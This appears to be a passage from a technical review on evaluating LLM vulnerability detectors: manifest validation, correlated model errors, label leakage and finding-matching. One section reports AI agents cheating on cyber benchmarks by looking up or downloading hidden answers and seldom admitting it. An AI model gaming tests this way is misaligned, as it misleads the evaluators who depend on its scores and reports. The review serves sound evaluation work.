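The vulnerabilities that rules miss are often important. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, of Airbnb, note that static tools miss flaws that depend on context, on how services interact, or on who should be allowed to do what. They collected confirmed vulnerabilities in Airbnb's code from outside researchers, security firms and the company's own engineers, and authorisation problems were heavily over-represented. This partly reflects how people look for vulnerabilities, but it suggests that a manifest filtered by static analysers would omit much of what a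 company like Airbnb needs a detector to find.

*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) has an extreme case of the same bias. The security company Snyk used its own static analyser to define all 44 reference vulnerabilities in ten JavaScript projects, so the analyser scores 100 percent by definition. The language model with the highest recall found 81 percent of the reference vulnerabilities, and 41 percent of its reports fell outside the reference set. Some of those reports may describe real vulnerabilities that the analyser missed, but the benchmark counts them all as noise.

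Static analysers also raise false alarms, so they can confirm a manifest entry for a vulnerability that doesn't exist. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) examines 5,896 false positives from conventional and model-based tools. In 63 percent of them, the tool had misclassified a point in the program, and in another 15 percent it had lost context from other functions. Requiring two analysers to agree would remove some of these errors but would also drop more real entries.

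A language model asked to review the analysers' output can be swayed by it, so its review is not an independent check. In *Trusting the Tool* (2026), models judged code after reading what they were told was evidence from static analysis. A false all-clear made them miss more real vulnerabilities. In the confirmation test, the detection rate fell significantly for four of seven models, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did less harm because the models often disputed them. AVIATOR is open to this problem because one of its models relies on Cppcheck's output. An organiser who wants two separate opinions should record the model's verdict before showing it the analyser's.

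### Agreement between models from different companies

A language model can judge manifest entries that no static rule covers. Having the generator recheck its own manifest is the weakest form of this check. Galea Curmi and Wilde had each model re-examine its own findings, but treated the result as a filter and not as independent proof. A model from another company is more likely to notice a mistake, but how much more likely depends on how strongly the two models' errors are correlated.

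Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that two models wrongly accept, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors, which is zero if the errors are unrelated. The share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each accept 20 percent of false claims and their errors are unrelated, 4 percent of false claims will pass both models. Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity, and measured average correlations of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. With these correlations, about 10 percent of false claims would pass both models if they came from the same family, and about 8 percent if they came from different families.

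Phantom entries are harder to catch than ordinary false claims because the generator has already made the mistake. The chance that a checker repeats it is the share of false claims that both models accept, divided by the 20 percent that the generator accepts. That chance is 20 percent if the models' errors are unrelated, 41 percent if the models come from different families, and 49 percent if they come from the same family. A checker would therefore miss about 4, 8 or 10 of the 20 phantoms, respectively. A more accurate checker from the generator's family that accepts only 10 percent of false claims would miss about 6 if the correlation stayed at 0.36.

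In this calculation, a checker's accuracy matters more than whether it comes from a different developer, and the measurements are consistent with this. When Gorbett and colleagues paired models from different families, the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent with one type of classifier, and rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent with another. These were factual claims, so the exact figures may differ for claims about code. Still, an organiser should look for the most accurate checker first and use the developer to choose between models that are about equally accurate.

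Adding checkers helps less when their errors are correlated than when they are independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged how the meanings of two sentences are related. With k judges and an average correlation of φ between their errors, a panel is worth k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. People also disagree on many of the items, so a panel may do better on security questions with clear answers.

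Even so, checkers with related errors can be useful. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) compared 48 programs that AI agents had written from one specification. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million test inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were unrelated. But when three programs voted on each answer, the average number of failures still fell from 387 to 131. Many shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. A vague scenario could cause the same problem in a game. If the request does not state who may read a file, the generator and every checker may make the same wrong assumption.

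Requiring two models to agree also removes some real vulnerabilities. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's study, about 38 of the 265 confirmed problems (14.3 percent) were found by only one model. A rule that a second model must find the same vulnerability unaided would have dropped all of them. The organiser can instead show the checker the manifest entry and ask whether it is true, but the entry may bias the checker, as *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) warns.

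The organiser can measure how serious this bias is by showing the checker a manifest entry with the matching clean sample and asking the same question. The clean sample lacks the vulnerability, so a checker that accepts the entry is wrong. A similar method from Gorbett and colleagues asks a model about pairs of opposite claims and counts how often it accepts both. In their tests, these contradictions exposed between 30 and 78 percent of the errors that two models shared. The method missed the other errors because the answers were consistent.

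The organiser should apply any of these checks to the manifest entries before scoring. For novel vulnerabilities, the Adversarial IaC Game instead applies its agreement check to the matches. Rejecting a false match prevents phantom concordance from raising recall, but a phantom left in the manifest still counts as a vulnerability that the detector missed. In the earlier example, rejecting all 18 false matches would lower measured recall from 78 to 60 percent, although the true figure is 75 percent.

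### Running the code: *CyberForge*

The strongest check is a proof of vulnerability. *CyberForge* requires one for every vulnerability that its models plant, as LAVA did for its bugs.

Lbath and colleagues took C and C++ projects from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. OSS-Fuzz supplies build scripts and harnesses (small programs that feed test inputs into a project's functions). The team accepted only projects that passed all their own tests in five runs, which left 100.

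*CyberForge* plants vulnerabilities in two ways. The first starts with functions that an existing harness can reach and ranks them by how likely a fault in each is to be triggered. A model makes a small edit to one of these functions and writes a proof. A fuzzer also searches for inputs that trigger the fault.

The second method can reach code that no harness covers. It selects places that resemble functions with known vulnerabilities or that model agents propose after exploring the project. One agent edits the code, another traces how outside input could reach the edited line, and a third writes a proof. If the proof fails, the system tries another proof and eventually another edit.

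Both methods have the same acceptance rule. The altered program must pass all the project's tests, and the proof must trigger the vulnerability in the altered program but not in the original. The tests check that the edit has not simply broken the program. Running the proof on both versions shows whether the edit introduced the vulnerability, because an input that crashes both triggers an older bug.

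One accepted case is in Guetzli, Google's program for compressing JPEG images. The proof is a 504-byte file containing a block with a stated length of 65,535 bytes. The original program compares the stated length with the data available and rejects the file. The altered program lacks this comparison and reads past the end of its input.

Lbath and colleagues needed 16,172 attempts to produce their 1,034 vulnerabilities, a yield of 6.4 percent. Generating them cost about $253 in electricity, or about 25 cents per vulnerability.

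A comparison of simpler versions of the second method shows why the proof is needed. When a model worked in a single pass, 68.2 percent of its attempts compiled and passed the tests, but none had a working proof. With the full process, 77.6 percent compiled and passed the tests, and 7.5 percent had a working proof. An organiser who accepts every edit that compiles and passes the tests could therefore end up with a manifest of mostly unconfirmed entries.

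The yield may understate how often the model planted a real vulnerability. Both methods failed most often because the proof never triggered, and some of those edits may have been vulnerable in a way the model could not demonstrate. The model was Gemma 4 31B, which is far from the strongest available, so a better one would probably confirm more. The acceptance rule also favours vulnerabilities that a model can trigger. If those are also easier to find, recall will be too high, as it is after filtering by static analysers.

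Lbath and colleagues also compared the planted edits with 300 real security patches, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For the number of functions changed, the distance was 0.165. At the number where the two sets differ most, the shares of edits that change that many functions or fewer are 16.5 percentage points apart. For comparison, they also calculated the distance between two groups of real patches.

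| Feature of the edit | Planted compared with real | Real compared with real |
|---|---|---|
| Functions changed | 0.165 | 0.190 |
| Files changed | 0.123 | 0.065 |
| Separate blocks of changed lines | 0.243 | 0.205 |

The main text of *CyberForge* gives only the result for functions, where the planted edits differ from real patches less than the two groups of real patches differ from each other. On the other two features, the planted edits differ more. Lbath and colleagues also name the numbers of changed and added lines as measures but give no distances for them. The comparison supports the modest claim that the edits are spread over the code roughly as real patches are, but it does not measure how hard the vulnerabilities are to find.

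### What running the code cannot confirm

A proof works best when a failure is easy to observe. *CyberForge* builds its programs with sanitizers, tools that report an error when a program misuses memory. Four types of error make up 57 percent of its vulnerabilities: reading outside a buffer, being off by one, using a null pointer and copying data without checking its size. It has two cases each of incorrect authorisation and improper access control.

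Authorisation flaws are harder to confirm because someone has to define what the program should allow. A script can show that an account outside the hospital received a patient's file, but this is a vulnerability only because the hospital asked for staff-only access. Pahwa and colleagues cover some of these flaws with exploit tests prepared in advance for each type of weakness. To test logic flaws like these, an organiser needs to write down the intended behaviour before the generator starts.

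A proof may also leave part of a manifest entry unconfirmed. When a missing length check makes a program read past the end of a buffer, the vulnerability's type could be CWE-125 (out-of-bounds read), CWE-130 (mishandled length) or CWE-20 (improper input validation). *CyberForge* contains vulnerabilities of all three types. The crash shows that the vulnerability is real, but not which of these labels the detector should have given.

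The result also depends on how the proof reaches the code. A harness can call a function directly with inputs that the finished program would never pass to it. In that case the proof shows a fault in the function, but an attacker may have no way to exploit that fault.

Each proof confirms only one entry and doesn't reveal unlisted vulnerabilities elsewhere in the code. Running a sample can't show that it is clean, because a failed search for a trigger doesn't prove that none exists. Organisers still need other checks for these cases and for entries without a proof. If they record which check confirmed each entry and report recall separately for each kind of check, readers can see whether the vulnerabilities confirmed by one kind were easier to find.

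### A benchmark without a check: *Beyond Single Bugs*

The previous section used *Beyond Single Bugs* as evidence that detectors do worse on files with several vulnerabilities. That evidence is weaker than it looks because Pushkar describes no step to confirm that the planted vulnerabilities are real.

The model Qwen2.5-32B planted all the vulnerabilities. It read each source file, chose suitable vulnerabilities from a list of 25 CWE types, and rewrote the file to include the requested number of them. Each file was 7,500 to 10,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). The requested types then became the ground truth. Pushkar told the model to keep the code working, but mentions no compilation, test, static analysis or manual inspection of the result. Qwen2.5-32B was also one of the five models tested as detectors.

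Llama-3.3-70B's recall on C files fell steadily as the number of requested vulnerabilities rose. Pushkar attributes this to models' tendency to stop after finding a few vulnerabilities. But the numbers could be exactly the same if some of the requested vulnerabilities were never planted, as the last row of this table shows.

| Vulnerabilities requested per file | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
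| Llama-3.3-70B's measured recall | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Vulnerabilities present per file, if failed planting caused the whole decline | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 4.4 |

The last row assumes that the generator always succeeds when asked for one vulnerability and that Llama finds 94 percent of real vulnerabilities regardless of how many a file contains. If the generator plants only 49 percent of the nine it was asked for, measured recall is 0.94 × 0.49, or 0.46, which is the reported figure. A planting rate of 49 percent is plausible for a 2024 model rewriting a long file. In the tests of AVIATOR, a single model working in one step had a lower success rate than that on the more complex functions.

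Failed planting alone probably does not explain the results of all five detectors. If it were the only cause, each detector's recall with nine requested vulnerabilities would be about 49 percent of its recall with one. It was 33 percent for GPT-4o-mini on C files and 21 percent for Qwen2.5-32B. Either these models really did worse on files with more vulnerabilities, or they reported fewer of the phantoms than Llama did. Qwen2.5-32B planted the vulnerabilities itself, but there is no sign that this helped, since it had the lowest recall of the five in every language and at every number of vulnerabilities.

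The precision figures are also hard to believe. Of the 80 in the results, 57 are exactly 1.0000 and 75 are at least 0.99. Pushkar notes that the original GitHub files may contain bugs and that correct reports of these count as false positives. Yet a precision of 1.0000 means that a model told to identify all vulnerabilities went through about a thousand long files and almost never named a type not on the list. By comparison, the general-purpose models that Dahiya and colleagues tested flagged between 15 and 46 percent of harmless functions. The scoring program may have discarded unlisted types before calculating precision, but Pushkar's description isn't enough to confirm or rule this out.

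At least one precision figure conflicts with another result in the same row. On C++ files with one requested vulnerability, Mistral-Small-3.2 gave exactly the right answer for 89.5 percent of the files. Precision is 1 for each of those files, so the average over all files can't be below 0.895, but the table gives 0.777.

The paper contains other errors. Mistral's figures for Python are identical to its figures for C. They probably belong to C, because they show 95 percent recall on files with one requested vulnerability, while the other four models range from 47 to 55 percent on Python files of that kind. The text gives Qwen2.5-72B a recall of 24 percent on C files with nine vulnerabilities, but the table gives 39 percent. The abstract reports recall below 30 percent on complex Python files, but the lowest Python figure in the table is 31 percent, and Llama's recall on Python rises from 51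 percent with one vulnerability to 59 percent with nine. The abstract also puts the dataset at 40,000 files, while the description of the method puts it at about 16,000.

A reader therefore can't determine how many of the requested vulnerabilities exist, or how much of the decline in recall comes from the detectors. The false-alarm rate is also unknown, because Pushkar reports no results for the clean files listed as part of the dataset.

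A small manual check would have answered the main question, which is whether the generator planted about half of the requested vulnerabilities or nearly all of them. Reviewers could have inspected 100 randomly chosen entries from the files with one vulnerability and 100 from those with nine, then estimated the planting rate for each group. At a rate near 50 percent, a sample of 100 has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish the two cases.

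## Keeping the answers from the detector

Once the manifest is accurate, the organiser has to prevent label leakage. The risk is greatest when the detector is an agent, which can open files, run commands and perhaps search the web. But even a model that receives only the code can pick up clues that have little to do with security.

### Answers in files the detector can open

The simplest leak is a manifest saved next to the code. Suppose an agent is reviewing the hospital's `storage.conf`. It lists the files in the directory, as any reviewer would, and sees `red_team_manifest.json`. If it opens that file, its recall could be close to 100 percent even if it knows nothing about cloud storage.

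A project's change history can leak the same information. If the generator edits a project under Git, which records changes, the latest change may be the planted vulnerability. An entry showing that line 12 went from `public_read = off` to `public_read = on` would reveal the vulnerability as clearly as a manifest.

Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, describe both kinds of leak in tests where agents repair known bugs. In one case, the agent had permission to read a directory that held the correct patch. Its first six actions all touched that directory, and its edits were identical to the patch. In another, the bug report mentioned an earlier bug, so the agent looked it up in the Git history and copied the fix. A human developer would have done the same, so leakage doesn't require intent to cheat.

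These leaks are common. Le and colleagues surveyed 13 benchmarks and datasets. Ten include what is needed to build and test the code, and six of those keep the full Git history, including the fix. None of the 13 blocks internet access at the network level.

Their own test system copies only the permitted files into the agent's container (an isolated environment for running programs), denies the agent administrator rights, and replaces the Git history with a single entry. *VEX-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can judge if a vulnerability is exploitable, also keeps the labels out of the container and removes the history. The Deception Benchmark, covered in the next section, also withholds its labels. In a game, the detector's container should hold the host code and nothing the generator or validator produced.

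### Clues in the code

A generator may reveal the vulnerability in a comment, such as `# access left open for the exercise`, or in a policy name, such as `insecure_access`. The detector can then report the right line even if it couldn't explain why open access is dangerous.

The generator's style can also give the answer away. This can happen when humans wrote the clean files, or when the planted passage is the only part of an existing project that a model wrote. *Peer Pressure* reduces this problem because the same author writes both its vulnerable and clean edits.

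Datasets for vulnerability detection had similar problems before language models wrote any of the samples. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) examines 39,757 code snippets, 26 percent of them labelled vulnerable, and finds accidental features that occur in only one of the two groups. VulDeePecker, a well-known detector at the time, relied on combinations of such features.

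A fixed number of vulnerabilities per file is another clue. Suppose every file has exactly two, and a detector has narrowed them down to four lines. It may report all four and get 50 percent precision, but if it has the fixed number, it can report only the two most suspicious lines. It also never has to decide that a file is clean. The organiser should vary the number and include files with none.

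In *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026), agents have to find and repair vulnerabilities planted in real projects. They receive a description of the likely threats but not the type, location or number of the vulnerabilities.

### Samples that models have trained on

Once an organiser publishes the samples, later models may train on them. A model trained on both `storage.conf` and its manifest can reproduce the three entries from memory.

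An experiment called CTFusion, cited in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026), gives an idea of the possible effect. It used capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string, the flag. Agents solved 14.4 percent of the challenges in a reused public set and 6.3 percent of those in live competitions. Some of this gap may be because the live challenges were harder.

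Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues keep 150 of their 250 tasks private for this reason. Each of their projects already had a publicly known vulnerability before they planted new ones. Their scoring program rejects the published fix for that vulnerability, so an agent can't pass by remembering it.

### A public original: *AttackonCTF*

When the generator edits public code, the detector can compare the altered version with the original. If `storage.conf` were a public template with one changed line, the comparison would reveal that line.

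In *AttackonCTF*, Rostami, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in HackTheSilicon, a hardware security competition they help run. The organisers plant vulnerabilities in open-source chip designs for contestants to find. Contestants have always been able to compare the modified designs with the originals, so they also had to submit a technical report and a working exploit for each vulnerability to show that they understood it. Language models can now produce a convincing report from the comparison alone.

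The experiment used three of the 2025 competitions, with 50 planted vulnerabilities of 27 CWE types. All three were based on OpenTitan, a public design for a security chip. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each played four detectors with different access to the original project:

| Detector | What the model received | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | Only the differences between the original and the altered code | 83.3% |
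| D2 | The altered code and similar passages retrieved from the project | 75.0% |
| D3 | The same as D2, plus records of past changes | 77.1% |
| D4 | The same as D2, plus descriptions of weaknesses from the CWE catalogue | 77.1% |

Rostami and colleagues take these similar rates as a sign that all four detectors mainly compare versions. The rates are weak evidence for this, since a detector that analysed the code could also find three quarters of the vulnerabilities.

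They then had a model rewrite parts of the designs without changing their function. One conventional tool checked that the new code compiled, and another checked that it was logically equivalent to the old code. The rewriting added harmless differences from the public original, so a difference no longer meant there was a vulnerability. They tested D1 and D4 with 10, 50 and 100 percent of this rewriting.

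According to the published summary, "detection accuracy" fell by 50 percent at the lightest setting and 78.6 percent at the fullest. Accuracy here means precision, and the percentages are relative to the starting value. The detailed results show falls of 48 to 55 percent at the lightest setting and 77 to 78 percent at the fullest. Recall fell much less, by 16 percent for D1 and 21 percent for D4 at the lightest setting, and by 35 and 37 percent at the fullest.

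The last two rows of this table are estimates calculated from precision and recall, assuming one correct finding for each vulnerability found.

| | D1, original code | D1, fully rewritten | D4, original code | D4, fully rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 83.3% | 54.3% | 77.1% | 48.9% |
| Precision | 67.2% | 15.5% | 69.2% | 15.3% |
| Findings | 62 | 175 | 56 | 160 |
| False alarms | 20 | 148 | 17 | 135 |

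Most of the fall in precision therefore came from false alarms, which increased seven- or eightfold. If D1 had missed the same vulnerabilities but raised only its original 20 false alarms, its precision would still have been about 57 percent. D1's additional false alarms are unsurprising because it sees only the differences, and the rewriting gave it many more to judge.

### Lost shortcuts or harder code?

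Rostami and colleagues argue that rewriting would barely affect a detector that analysed security, because the code still does the same thing. But detectors also get worse on rewritten code when they have no original to compare it with. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) reports this for changes as simple as renaming variables, reordering code or reformatting it.

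The size of the effect depends on the model. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) tested four kinds of rewriting, and one small model, UniXcoder, lost 0.1 percent on average while others lost more. It's hard to tell from this how much Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 would lose. The rewriting in *AttackonCTF* was partly meant to obscure cues that matter for security, so it would also make genuine analysis harder.

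The experiment did not include a detector without access to the original. Running one on both versions of the code would show how much of D4's 28-percentage-point drop in recall came from harder code and how much from losing the comparison with the original. For example, if the same model's recall without the original fell from 55 to 45 percent, harder code would account for about 10 points of D4's drop and the lost comparison for the other 18. If it also fell by 28 points, there would be no sign that D4 had relied on the comparison.

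This control isn't perfect, because a model may remember OpenTitan from its training. To avoid that problem, the organiser could apply the same rewriting to the original design and give D4 that version for comparison. The code would be just as hard to read, but the differences would again point to the planted vulnerabilities. If recall returned to about 77 percent, the organiser would know that the fall came from the lost shortcut.

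*AttackonCTF* shows that the scores depend heavily on how the code differs from the original, but we won't know how much of the 75 to 83 percent came from comparing versions until someone runs these controls.

Comparing versions is sometimes legitimate. In SWE-Duel, the detector's job is to review a change, so it has to see the change. But the score then measures change review and is only weak evidence of how well the detector would search a codebase with no earlier version. Even a test of change review needs many harmless changes, because most changes in real projects don't introduce vulnerabilities.

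### How often agents find the answers

Most of the evidence on agents comes from capture-the-flag tests, and the published rates of cheating differ greatly. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched old test records at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body. They found that agents had succeeded by looking up solutions in at least 0.3 percent of the records for Cybench, a widely used set of challenges.

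Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) found far more in *Every Model Cheats*, where they ran 22 models on 23 Cybench challenges with web access and no rule against looking up solutions. Of 210 successful runs, 78 (37.1 percent) involved what they call cheating. Those 78 were 15 percent of all runs. They also counted a search as cheating if it named the challenge or its competition, even if the agent found no solution. Searching broke no rule in this condition, so "cheating" may be the wrong word, but the score still doesn't measure the intended skill.

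The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted attempts that broke the rules of its cyber tests, whether or not they worked. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rate ranged from 7.8 percent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4.

In *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026), human reviewers found at least one attempt to exploit the test in 69 percent of 456 agent runs. The researchers selected these runs from more than 31,000 and included some where exploits were deliberately elicited, so 69 percent isn't an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary use.

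Kouremetis and colleagues found that explicit instructions reduced cheating. A short rule against looking up or directly reading the answer cut the share of tasks in which agents tried to do so from 33.0 to 18.6 percent. A sterner version, which listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure, cut it to 8.5 percent. The share of tasks solved without cheating rose from 26.1 percent to 36.0 percent with the short rule and 34.4 percent with the sterner one. But the sterner rule reduced only web searches for the answer, from 161 cases to 25. Cases of agents looking for the answer in the test environment rose from 15 to 20.

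Rules therefore can't replace isolation. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues let their agents connect only to the model itself. *VEX-Bench* allows web searches, but its labels, which security experts wrote, are unpublished. A game with fresh samples can take either approach if the samples and manifests aren't online. One agent in the *BenchShield* collection downloaded the hidden labels from its task's public repository. Another agent did the same task honestly, and both got full marks.

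Asking the model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models described their attempts to cheat as wrong less than half the time, and often didn't mention them in their visible reasoning. Searching the records for suspicious commands doesn't work well either. Milner and colleagues' simple keyword search flagged 28.2 percent of the successes backed by a real exploit and 29.0 percent of those that weren't.

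Results were better when language models reconstructed each run step by step and people checked the unclear cases. Depending on the benchmark, a visible exploit backed 62 to 87 percent of the flags that agents recovered. Agents had worked out some of the rest by reasoning, so not all of them were leaks. Counting only the backed successes lowered every model's score by 17 to 23 percent and changed the ranking.

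An organiser can also look for leaks before running any detector. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built an agent called BenchJack that tries to get a high score without doing the task. Across ten popular agent benchmarks, it found 219 flaws, including answers shipped with the test, and it got near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks. None of the ten is specifically about finding vulnerabilities, but a game could have the same flaws.

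Repairs worked on four benchmarks that were well designed to begin with. After up to three rounds of repairs, BenchJack could exploit fewer than 10 percent of their tasks, and none in two of the benchmarks. Repairs often failed where the agent and the scoring program shared an environment, so the two are best separated from the start.

### Tests to run before trusting a score

Closing the known routes doesn't prove that no others exist. Five inexpensive tests can reveal leaks that the organiser didn't think of.

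**Clean samples from the same generator.** As in the hospital example, a detector that raises the same alarm in vulnerable files and their clean versions is probably relying on the scenario rather than the code. The organiser should also run it on clean code written by people. If it raises alarms on 40 percent of the generator's clean files but only 5 percent of the human-written ones, and the extra alarms are false, it may be reacting to the generator's style.

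A **trivial classifier** is a simple program that learns to separate vulnerable from clean samples using only features such as length, layout and the number of comments. If these features don't reveal the label, it should be right about half the time on an equal mix of both. On 200 new files, chance alone would rarely shift its accuracy by more than about seven points, so 70 percent accuracy means the style of the samples is revealing the label.

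Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, ran a similar test on three datasets of real functions. Their classifier used word counts but not word order. The third column of this table gives the F1 of a program that calls every function vulnerable, calculated from the share of vulnerable functions.

| Dataset | Functions labelled vulnerable | F1 if all are called vulnerable | F1 from word counts | F1 of the best published model |
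|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 4.5% | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| DiverseVul | 5.4% | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.48 |
| Devign | 47.9% | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.68 |

The BigVul result is a clear warning of a leak. On Devign, F1 gives no evidence of one, because calling everything vulnerable scores higher than 0.62, even though 0.62 is close to the best model's score. Word counts are also a poor way to check configuration files for leaks, because a word such as `public_read` may be the vulnerability itself.

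**The same code without comments.** The organiser removes the comments, replaces telling names with neutral ones, and runs the detector again. *LLMxCPG* (2025) includes both changes in its tests of whether a detector relies on superficial features. If recall falls from 80 to 50 percent, the comments or names probably gave answers away. But some comments are legitimate evidence, such as a note that only staff may read a file, which helps a detector recognise an authorisation vulnerability. The organiser should therefore make the same changes to code with real vulnerabilities, and suspect a leak if recall falls much further on the planted ones.

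The organiser can check for leaks by giving the detector the instructions, scenario and file names, but not the code, and asking it to guess what the manifest contains. For a hospital's storage, missing encryption is an easy guess. Suppose the guesses match 40 percent of the manifest entries by type. The organiser then compares the same guesses with manifests from other scenarios. If the match rate falls to 15 percent, the scenario is giving away the answers. If it stays near 40 percent, the generator plants the same few types everywhere. If the detector guesses a correct line number, it has probably seen the sample before, which is a more serious problem.

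To test whether a detector has trained on the published samples, the organiser can make new ones with the same generator and settings, then compare the detector's recall on the two sets. Higher recall on the old samples suggests that the detector trained on them, unless they are easier. To check whether they are easier, the organiser can run the same comparison on a model whose training ended before the old samples came out. If the detector shows a gap and the earlier model doesn't, leakage is the likelier explanation.

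A small gap between an agent's scores on public and private tasks is weak evidence of a leak. Across the 11 agents in *CWE-bench*, success rates on the 100 public tasks and the 150 private ones differed by an average of 2.7 percentage points, ignoring direction. One agent did 7.8 points better on the public tasks, and another did 6.3 points better on the private ones. Taking direction into account, the agents averaged only 0.7 points better on the public tasks, so there is no sign of a general leak.

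## Scoring the detector's findings

After the detector searches the code without seeing the manifest, the evaluator decides which findings match it. Two models rarely describe the same vulnerability in the same words, so the score depends on how close a match has to be and who judges it.

### Pairing findings with manifest entries

Suppose a detector reviews the hospital's `storage.conf`. The manifest has three entries: the patient records lack encryption, any account can read them, and the access log is public. The detector reports four findings:

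- A: `patient_records` has no encryption setting.
- B: The access policy lets any account read `patient_records`.
- C: `patient_records` is public, so people can read it without signing in.
- D: Nothing in the configuration requires an encrypted connection, so patient records can cross the network in plain text.

Findings A and B are correct. Finding C has the same type as the third entry but names the wrong resource, because the public bucket is `access_logs`. Finding D is true if this service accepts unencrypted connections by default, but the generator didn't list it.

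A judge compares every finding with every entry and gives each pair a similarity score. These illustrative scores run from 0 to 1:

| Finding | Entry 1: records not encrypted | Entry 2: any account can read records | Entry 3: log is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The scoring program then pairs findings with entries, using each at most once, to make the total similarity as high as possible. Here it pairs A with entry 1, B with entry 2 and C with entry 3, for a total of 2.45. A pair counts as a match only if its score reaches a threshold, which the evaluator has to set.

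| Threshold | Matches | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (strict) | A, B | 2/4 = 0.50 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| 0.5 (lenient) | A, B, C | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/3 = 1.00 |

Both rows score the same findings from the detector. Strict matching correctly rejects C, because an engineer who acted on it would check the wrong bucket and leave the log public. The lenient precision of 0.75 equals the true precision only because the mistake of counting C as correct cancels out the mistake of counting D as wrong.

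Terry uses the Hungarian algorithm to choose the pairs in the Adversarial IaC Game. With four findings and three entries, a program could try all 24 ways of giving each entry its own finding. With 100 of each, there are too many ways to try, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing in a number of steps that grows roughly with the cube of the lists' length.

Accepting pairs from the highest score down is simpler than using the Hungarian algorithm, but it can lose matches. Suppose a vague finding, that outsiders can read the hospital's files, scores 0.80 with entry 2 and 0.75 with entry 3, while a more precise finding scores 0.70 with entry 2 and 0.10 with entry 3. The simpler method matches the vague finding to entry 2 and leaves the precise one without a match. The Hungarian algorithm matches the vague finding to entry 3 and the precise one to entry 2, so both count at the lenient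 threshold. The program should discard pairs below the threshold before running the algorithm. Otherwise the algorithm may choose one excellent pair and one below the threshold when two acceptable pairs were available.

One-to-one pairing also stops a detector from earning three true positives by describing the missing encryption in three ways. Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026) use it for this purpose in *From Controlled to the Wild*, which tests agents that attack web applications. Their judge lists every entry that a finding might plausibly describe, and the Hungarian algorithm then credits each entry at most once. They count the leftover duplicates separately, which is better than calling them false positives because a repeated true report wastes a reader's time but doesn't mislead anyone.

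How the generator words its manifest also affects the matching. Conde and colleagues warn that when an entry is very general, a judge can't tell whether a finding matches it or only belongs to the same broad class of vulnerability. The judge may also reject a correct finding if the entry is very specific and the detector found the vulnerability by another route. An organiser can catch both problems by matching a few dozen findings by hand and using those matches to set the threshold, before seeing any detector's score.

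### What counts as the same vulnerability

The vulnerability's type is the easiest thing to compare. *Towards Behavior Tree-Guided Vulnerability Detection with Lightweight LLMs* (2026) applies three rules of decreasing strictness. The first requires the exact CWE number, the second also accepts the name of the weakness, and the third accepts any explanation close in meaning to the official CWE description. A program measures that closeness by turning both texts into lists of numbers and comparing them. None of the rules depends on where the vulnerability is, so finding C would pass all three if the detector labelled it CWE-552.

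*From SFT to RL* (2026) describes a type rule that also accepts a direct parent or child in the CWE catalogue. This is reasonable when two labels differ only in detail, but it can also match a finding to a separate vulnerability. For example, entry 1 has type CWE-311. Finding D has type CWE-319 (sending sensitive data in plain text), which is a child of CWE-311. A detector that reported D but missed the unencrypted files would get credit for entry 1.

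For this reason, *From SFT to RL* uses root-cause matching by default, so a finding counts only if it correctly explains why the code is vulnerable. *Beyond True or False* (2026) does the same and records a correct verdict with the wrong reasoning as a separate outcome. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, two researchers instead checked by hand that the vulnerability class, web address and parameter matched the public proof. This rule is strict and clear for web applications, but it can't be fully applied to a missing setting in a configuration file, which has no parameter to compare.

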